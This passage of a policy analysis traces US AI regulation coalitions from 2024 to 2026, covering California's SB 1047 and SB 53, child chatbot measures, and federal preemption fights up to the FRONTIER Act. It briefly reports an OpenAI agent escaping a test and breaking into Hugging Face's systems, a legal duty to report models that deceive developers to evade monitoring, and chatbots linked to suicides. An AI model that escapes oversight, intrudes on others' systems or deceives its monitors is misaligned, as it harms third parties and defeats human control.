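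Agreeing to the Declaration is easy, however, because signatories only have to "agree with the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, leads a Microsoft team set up to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). He may well believe that his version would satisfy the conditions for lifting a ban, but a text that both he and the Pause AI campaign can sign leaves a lot undecided. The institute also found that 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI, but hardly anybody would deny that, and such agreement is weak evidence of how much they care about the issue. The institute has also committed up to $8 million to advertising in five states, and the campaign group Ekō runs a petition for the Declaration.

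### Who signed and who did not

By late 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Common Cause and Public Citizen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. They can still support the declaration, because most of its principles make sense to someone who has never heard of the extinction argument.

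Some signatories do come from outside the AI safety camp. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed as an individual. In 2023, when Hinton was warning of machines taking over, she argued publicly that the danger in AI lay in the corporations that controlled it. Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC for decades and opposed EFF's deal in 1994, now runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed as an organisation. EFF, the ACLU, CDT and EPIC are not on the list of organisations.

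The evidence doesn't support reading that as a boycott. The programme for New Orleans lists Calli Schroeder, who directs EPIC's work on AI and human rights, and Ranya Ahmed, the ACLU's head of analytics, among the participants. Staff can attend a meeting even if their employer isn't ready to endorse 33 principles. The AI adviser to Demand Progress, which helped lead the campaigns against SOPA and Section 702, also took part. In a note in the programme, the group calls the tension between AI ethics and AI safety counterproductive for both.

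In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups launched the People's AI Action Plan against the Trump administration's AI policy. Its members included the Algorithmic Justice League, Gebru's institute, CDT and EPIC. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety did not join. EFF and the ACLU did not either, so they are missing from the AI ethics camp's list as well. Of the 42 organisations whose logos appear at the top of the Declaration, only five had joined the earlier plan: the American Federation of Teachers, the Economic Security Project, Ekō, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. The full list of 313 may contain more, but the two coalitions had mostly different members.

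The People's AI Action Plan objects to AI in immigration enforcement and policing, to pollution from data centres, and to employers using AI to cut labour costs. It also holds that affected people should be able to decide that some systems are never used. The draft Declaration discussed in New Orleans has principles on liberty and privacy but none on discrimination, policing, immigration or the environment. Bannon and a civil rights group would disagree on those subjects, and leaving them out probably made its broad support possible. The civil rights groups that abandoned the 2024 privacy bill once it lost its section on discrimination are unlikely to see a text that never had one as their own.

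Digital rights groups may have other objections to the Declaration. Mandatory labels on AI-generated content are a form of compelled speech, and EFF has argued that watermarks won't curb disinformation. A ban on developing certain software is hard to reconcile with the principle, which EFF's lawyers established in the 1990s, that code is speech. Protecting children from chatbots usually requires checking everyone's age, and EFF has long been one of the main critics of age verification. Humans First, an activist group with ties to Trump's movement whose staff have signed the Declaration, campaigned for a Florida bill that would bar children from companion chatbots without a parent's permission. Spitfire News reports that the bill's opponents include people who object to age verification and digital identity documents. These possible objections are inferred from the groups' past positions,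 and the groups have not given them as reasons for not signing.

In 2025, after campaigners had defeated a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said that it is easy to agree on "what we don't want" and harder to agree on what to ask for. She is quoted in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*. Ethics and safety advocates have had less trouble agreeing when they only had to oppose something. CDT, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Future of Life Institute all appear on a joint letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute.

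## California's AI safety bills, 2024 to 2026

AI safety advocates made their most serious attempts to pass a law of their own in California, home to most of the leading AI companies. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on the most powerful models. Each had three sponsors, two of which sponsored both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047 and had a somewhat broader coalition. Anyone planning a similar campaign would want to know which of these changes mattered more.

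### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. An official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out what their developers would have had to do:

- secure the model, and be able to shut it down completely, before starting to train it
- assess before release whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties
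- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk
- hire an outside auditor to check their compliance

If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the bill would have let the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and started planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

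The sponsors were a mixed group. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Encode Justice began in 2020, when a high-school student, Sneha Revanur, organised against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring software, a typical AI ethics cause. Economic Security California Action campaigns on poverty and corporate power, and CalCompute gave it a reason to care about the bill, since only large companies can afford computing on that scale.

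Supporters of SB 1047 included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* (2024). Consumer Watchdog argued that nobody had made Facebook show its products were safe, and that the state shouldn't repeat the mistake. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred film and television figures urged Newsom to sign the bill.

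OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Anthropic asked for changes, Wiener made several of them, and the company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Pelosi and two of the eight, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Diaz Barragán, had resisted the federal privacy bill of 2022 to protect California's own privacy law, so their support for the state's freedom to regulate technology companies evidently varied by case.

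One of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical extreme risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

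AI ethics advocates had been making Lofgren's argument for years. Here it helped opponents of a safety bill, regardless of what the ethics advocates thought of the bill. The quarrel between the two camps lets a politician who wants to refuse one camp use the other's arguments, and neither camp dwells on this problem when writing about the other.

### What changed in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted a group of experts to advise the state, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose how they manage risks, report serious incidents, and let outsiders evaluate their models.

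SB 53 came only partly from this report, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it there. Wiener had introduced the bill months earlier with two provisions carried over from SB 1047, CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, so the vote doesn't show how senators felt about regulating AI companies. Wiener added the report's recommendations in July. By the time the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, he had cut it back again to satisfy opponents.

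| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for firms with over $500 million in revenue |
| Before release | Reasonable safeguards, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
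| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, if assessing or managing safety risks is their job |

Wiener's July text required outside audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The September amendments removed the audit requirement and lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the main duties.

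The bigger change is in what a company can be penalised for. SB 1047 would have penalised a developer whose model did serious harm. Under SB 53 the attorney general can act if a company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. The law sets no standard for the framework, so a company that writes an undemanding one and follows it has complied. Anthropic argued for the law, saying it would turn voluntary practices into obligations and that without it companies might relax their safety programmes to compete. That is a real benefit, though a company can still relax its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

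SB 53 covers loss of control, but it mostly requires reports only after someone has been harmed. Companies must report a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

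### Who backed SB 53

The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, and the other two sponsors stayed. A letter published by Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, had 34 signatories that August. Most were AI safety organisations or small technology firms, but the California Federation of Labor Unions and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also signed. A month later, more than fifty organisations had registered support with the Assembly committee, including the service workers' union SEIU California and several parents' groups.

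Anthropic, which had written a cautious letter in 2024, formally supported SB 53 and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom in August asking him to harmonise California's rules with national ones and avoid a patchwork of state laws. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had thanked Newsom for the 2024 veto, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further. It called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive.

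The privacy organisations Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Public Interest Privacy Center registered support, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Marc Rotenberg's current group. EFF, the ACLU, EPIC and CDT are not listed as supporters or opponents. Their absence does not show indifference or hostility, because an organisation can have a view without registering it with a committee.

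But the bill offered them little. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing something like a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Software that wrongly cut off thousands of people's medical benefits would not qualify. A late amendment also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, which includes much of the surveillance that digital rights groups fight.

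### A weaker bill or a broader coalition?

Both bills passed the legislature, so the 2024 coalition was already strong enough to win everything except the governor's signature. The remaining question is why the governor changed his mind.

Newsom's stated reasons do little to explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he criticised in 2024, and it adds a test of company revenue that his own experts had warned against. Trade groups pointed this out to the committee. Like SB 1047, the law doesn't take into account whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. If these had been his main objections, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

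A third bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, helps to separate the two explanations. It would have required companies to make companion chatbots meet basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. The bill targeted a risky use of AI, as Newsom had asked, and Common Sense Media sponsored it on behalf of children, a very sympathetic constituency. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry campaign.

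So a demanding bill with popular backing failed twice, and an undemanding one passed. This favours the first explanation, but it is the record of only one governor, and there is no weak bill with narrow support for comparison. The coalition probably kept the issue on the agenda. It had put a bill on Newsom's desk that he felt he had to answer with a promise, and within months two of its three sponsors returned to press him to keep it.

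New York provides a similar example. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with duties much like SB 53's but penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring the text closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, while keeping the 72-hour deadline. By then the companies could cite California's signed law as the reasonable compromise, and supporters of a federal override were already attacking both states' laws.

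### Common Sense Media's deal with OpenAI

After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure modelled on the bill, taking the issue to voters as Alastair Mactaggart had done with privacy in 2018. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, filed its own measure in December that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Each measure stated that whichever got more votes would prevail, so OpenAI could have defeated the stronger one by winning more votes for its own, without persuading anybody to vote no.

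On 9 January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) listed its terms. Companies would have to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone under 18
- stop chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent
- give parents controls, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm
- obtain parental consent before selling or sharing children's data, and stop targeting advertising at them
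- submit to independent audits, with results going to the attorney general

James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said that competing measures would only confuse voters and that this one was the strongest of its kind in the country. The deal brought him real gains, because the company that had helped defeat his bill in October now endorsed audits and a ban on simulated romance.

Eight child safety and technology groups criticised the text in a letter to legislators on 4 February. Four of them had supported SB 53 alongside Common Sense Media five months earlier. As Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) read it, the measure defined severe harm as significant physical injury, leaving out mental distress. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and only over procedural failings, with penalties of at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful. The public would never see the audits.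 The measure also appeared to bar class actions under any law over harm to children from AI. A company had to alert parents only once its system concluded that a child "will" come to severe harm, and even then it could decide that an alert was not in the child's interest.

One of the groups' weaker objections was that OpenAI would probably escape the privacy rules because it was a nonprofit, but its business had been a for-profit corporation since October 2025. They had a stronger objection to the amendment rules, which would have required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for any later change and allowed only changes that furthered the measure's purposes. Mactaggart's 2020 privacy initiative limits amendments in a similar way, but here the limits would have protected the terms OpenAI had agreed to.

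The critics also objected to how the deal was negotiated. John Bennett, head of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out the advocates working with Bauer-Kahan, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He said the usual tactic is to file a very strong measure and use it as leverage in the legislature. Other civil liberties groups made a similar complaint about EFF in 1994.

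The measure never reached the voters. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, and by 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead, a decision that Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed in a joint statement with Encode. In March EPIC (2026) joined a letter that still sought a formal withdrawal. The signatories noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Members of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition were blindsided to learn that OpenAI was secretly funding it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, and one nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling".

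The fight returned to the legislature, where Common Sense Media praised a new set of chatbot bills on 26 March. One of these, SB 1119, passed on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. It limits minors' time with chatbots, requires independent audits, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Families can sue in some circumstances, which legislators narrowed on 28 August. OpenAI (2026) dated its letter of support the same day. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety Bill Passed* reports that Altman had tried to reach the governor the week before, but that it is unclear whether he influenced the changes.

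SB 1119 is better for families on lawsuits and alerts than the ballot measure would have been, and a later legislature can strengthen it by an ordinary vote. The groups that refused the deal can fairly claim they were right. Steyer can reply that OpenAI's public acceptance of audits, age checks and parental alerts in January made it awkward for the company to fight them in August, and that a governor who had vetoed AB 1064 a year earlier now had the industry's best-known company asking him to sign SB 1119.

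Digital rights groups did not all support the children's campaigners. EPIC had written its own model chatbot bill. EFF asked Newsom to veto AB 1709, which requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for under-16s or bar under-16s from their platforms. Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 1119. EFF objected that the definition was so broad that it amounted to a ban, and would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

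## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Companies that dislike a state's AI law can ask Congress to override it, as they have with California's privacy law. Since 2025 the White House has helped them. AI safety, consumer, child safety, civil rights and digital rights groups have been on the same side in this fight more often than in any other. For the first year, these groups tried to block preemption. In June 2026 two members of Congress offered federal rules for the most powerful models in exchange for overriding some state laws, and the groups began to disagree about whether to accept.

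### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025. It was a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of sixty votes. Under the Byrd rule, such bills may deal only with budget matters, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, required states to comply with the moratorium to receive a share of extra broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, according to Inside Privacy. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

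Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the preemption provision as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also backed it. Americans for Tax Reform argued that state-by-state rules made little sense because AI crosses state lines.

State officials, advocates and bereaved parents opposed the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation under Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, published a letter from legislators in all fifty states. Forty state attorneys general had written the month before. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a letter that 17 Republican governors signed. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote. One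 of them, Megan Garcia, had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. PBS quotes her calling the moratorium a licence to market dangerous products "with impunity".

Conservative media took up the issue. According to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators to reject an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. In the version of the story that Cheddar carried, Davis also told AP that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and the commerce secretary. This is Davis's own account of his influence, but he reached an audience that no digital rights group could have reached.

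Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a compromise that would cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. A law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Since almost any law puts some burden on the companies it covers, courts would have had to decide which laws qualified. According to IAPP, CDT warned that this might lead to a flood of lawsuits and a new kind of patchwork.

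Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June, within a day of its announcement. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal online privacy law. At about 4:30 the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption, because Cruz avoided a contested vote. He voted for removal once he had lost, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it. Democrats held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to strike the moratorium. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. These were reasons to protect particular state laws, and most of the senators who held them did not object to overriding others. The advocacy groups had kept the subject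 in the news, but Republican governors and a senator from a state with a music industry probably decided the outcome.

### Preemption without Congress

The proposal returned in November 2025, when Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state ones (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders looked to pass it through the annual defence bill, a must-pass bill that had carried an extension of Section 702 in 2023. On 26 November, members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the plan (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). The leaders dropped it from the bill that December.

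Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state's statute, so the order works indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal broadband money, the same form of pressure Cruz had used.

EPIC has responded to each of these moves separately from the coalitions around AI safety groups. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers its campaign. The day after Trump signed the order, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called it "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", and three days later he argued in an article that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress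 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the same day EPIC called it "light on protection". MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* quotes ARI's Carson as saying, "This is Mad Max for the AI industry". ARI and EPIC were making much the same case to the same reporters.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Under implied preemption, a federal law can displace a state law without mentioning it, for example when it is impossible to obey both. EPIC replied on 31 July that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. By late November neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

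Colorado shows that the administration may not need a federal preemption law to weaken state AI laws. The state's 2024 AI Act, the sort of law that AI ethics advocates had long wanted, required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with one based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were not the only pressure, since legislators had already amended the act once. In Connecticut that spring, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

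Some of EPIC's partners from the surveillance campaign disagree with it on preemption. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026) supports temporary preemption, arguing that a pause would give Congress time to write a national framework while existing laws continued to apply.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The companies' case for a single rulebook has some merit. A developer cannot easily train a separate version of a model for each state, and by CCIA's count states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure is much less persuasive. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)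 points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

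Most of the groups that had fought the moratorium rejected the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal", Gizmodo reports. Union leaders were a "hard no", and the Texas Republican Chip Roy described preemption as a non-starter, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress on 16 June to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

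Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who works on AI safety, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than no bill (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Privacy advocates had also had to decide in 2022 whether to accept preemption to get a federal framework.

The sponsors gained a reason to hurry that July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own and that the company had left safeguards off for the test (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the incident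 as exactly the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The text published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts heavier duties on larger developers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks before deploying it, and must tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce about critical safety incidents. A loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, which is stricter than California's SB 53.
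- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Every year they must hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
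- If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can bring ten years in prison.

The bill also narrowed preemption to outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The table shows how much the proposals had changed in a year.

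| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions subject to a "burden" test | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety frameworks and fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws in three areas of frontier safety | Permanent | Audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders |
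| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker laws in those areas | Full text not released | Much the same |

### Are federal audits worth the price?

The new text changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology and had opposed the June draft, called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. Bullock now thought it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* collects similar praise. The office chose the most favorable quotations, but several still came with conditions. Encode AI, a sponsor of SB 53, thought important issues remained. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies how to audit AI companies, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements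 were ready.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected mainly to the bill's timing, because preemption would start at once while the market of licensed verifiers would take years to build. The bill's deadlines support the objection. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks, and the government would have six months to write the rules for verifiers. California could meanwhile lose the power to enforce SB 53, whose duties already apply. The sponsors could easily fix this by making preemption start on the same day as the federal duties.

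The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause but also made it permanent, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years. Defenders of state authority would therefore need to pass a repeal to restore the states' powers.

ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to ordinary consumer and patient safety laws, and the wording gives some grounds for that fear. The sections on disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risk, but the section on reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model. If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors, a company might argue that Congress had forbidden the requirement. The bill protects state laws that don't single out AI developers, but a reporting rule written for AI would single them out.

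Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the most capable models could fall outside the law, and states could not require those models' developers to publish a framework either.

Still, the bill would give people mainly worried about catastrophe much more than any state has offered. It would bring back the mandatory outside audits that Scott Wiener had to remove from SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day instead of $1 million per violation. It would also let the government stop a model before it did any harm. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the state laws the bill targets as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which AI safety advocates wanted. They would therefore mostly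 be trading away their own laws, whereas supporters of the 2022 privacy bill in other states were offering to give up California's.

The other groups would gain and lose much less, at least on paper, because states could still apply civil rights and privacy laws to companies that use AI. The dangers for them are the precedent and how a court might interpret "developer". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is on the AI safety side of the argument. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, it accepts narrow preemption only in exchange for a strong federal framework, and wants the government to supply the audits itself until a private market exists. Safety advocates and other groups don't divide neatly over preemption, since Public Knowledge, a consumer group, was readier to accept the bill than ARI was.

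### The letter of 16 September 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as reported by Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Attention turned to the Senate, which was working on a framework of its own. On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to its leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They wanted:

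- the government, "not AI companies", to set binding and enforceable safety standards
- mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them
- a strong federal floor that left states free to go further

These demands go beyond the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers weigh a model's benefits against its risks before releasing it and would set a ceiling on state law in its three areas. Public Knowledge signed the letter about the time it was endorsing the bill. The group can consistently back the best available text while asking the Senate for a better one, but it is unclear what it would do if the Senate offered nothing more.

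The letter is the closest AI safety advocates and their usual sceptics have come to agreeing on the main point of the 2023 quarrel. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Eight of the twenty organisations work mainly on AI safety and policy, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. The other twelve include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Demand Progress Action, the lobbying arm of Demand Progress.

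The evidence seems to have changed. In 2023 AI safety advocates were asking people to worry about machines that did not exist yet. The September letter cites whistleblowers and that summer's incidents of models "escaping human oversight", which a consumer organisation can treat as it would any defective product. The word "plausibly" also helps, because a signatory can accept it without believing that extinction is likely.

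EFF, EPIC, CDT, the ACLU, the AI Now Institute and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights did not sign the letter, and none has said publicly why. EPIC would presumably agree with the demand for a floor, since it spent the year defending state laws. But the signatories asked for nothing on discrimination, surveillance or the police, and they named whistleblower protection and children's chatbots as the next priorities. Colorado had weakened its law against AI discrimination that May, and the letter did not mention it. CDT and the Leadership Conference had signed with the Future of Life Institute when the demand was simply to stop the moratorium, which suggests that they stayed off the later letter because of its text rather than its other signatories.

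### Children and age checks

Children's safety has been the campaign's most effective argument with Republicans, but it is also the issue on which its members disagree most. Common Sense Media defended the states' authority "to protect their residents" in a letter with Encode AI, the children's group Fairplay, the Young People's Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Garcia's letter and Blackburn's change of mind were also based on children's safety.

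But EFF has for years opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, the federal law that Blackburn wanted first. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and EFF expects them to respond by removing lawful material and checking everyone's age. People would then have to hand over an identity document or a face scan to read or speak online, which would harm those who lack documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. The Institute for Family Studies has promoted age verification laws, and Common Sense Media's abandoned ballot measure with OpenAI would have required companies to estimate their users' ages.

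Preemption makes this disagreement awkward for EFF, because defending states' right to legislate on AI means defending their right to require age checks. The FRONTIER Act would expressly let states keep laws protecting minors from AI, including those on "age verification", so EFF would still have to fight such laws state by state if the bill passed.

The exemption for children's laws does not appear to have divided the coalition so far, though it looks like a way to do so because it removes the reason many conservatives and parents had for joining. The FRONTIER Act had contained the exemption for eight weeks when Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed the September letter. Both groups still asked for a floor covering all state AI rules, even though the exemption met their own demand. They may simply have distrusted its wording.

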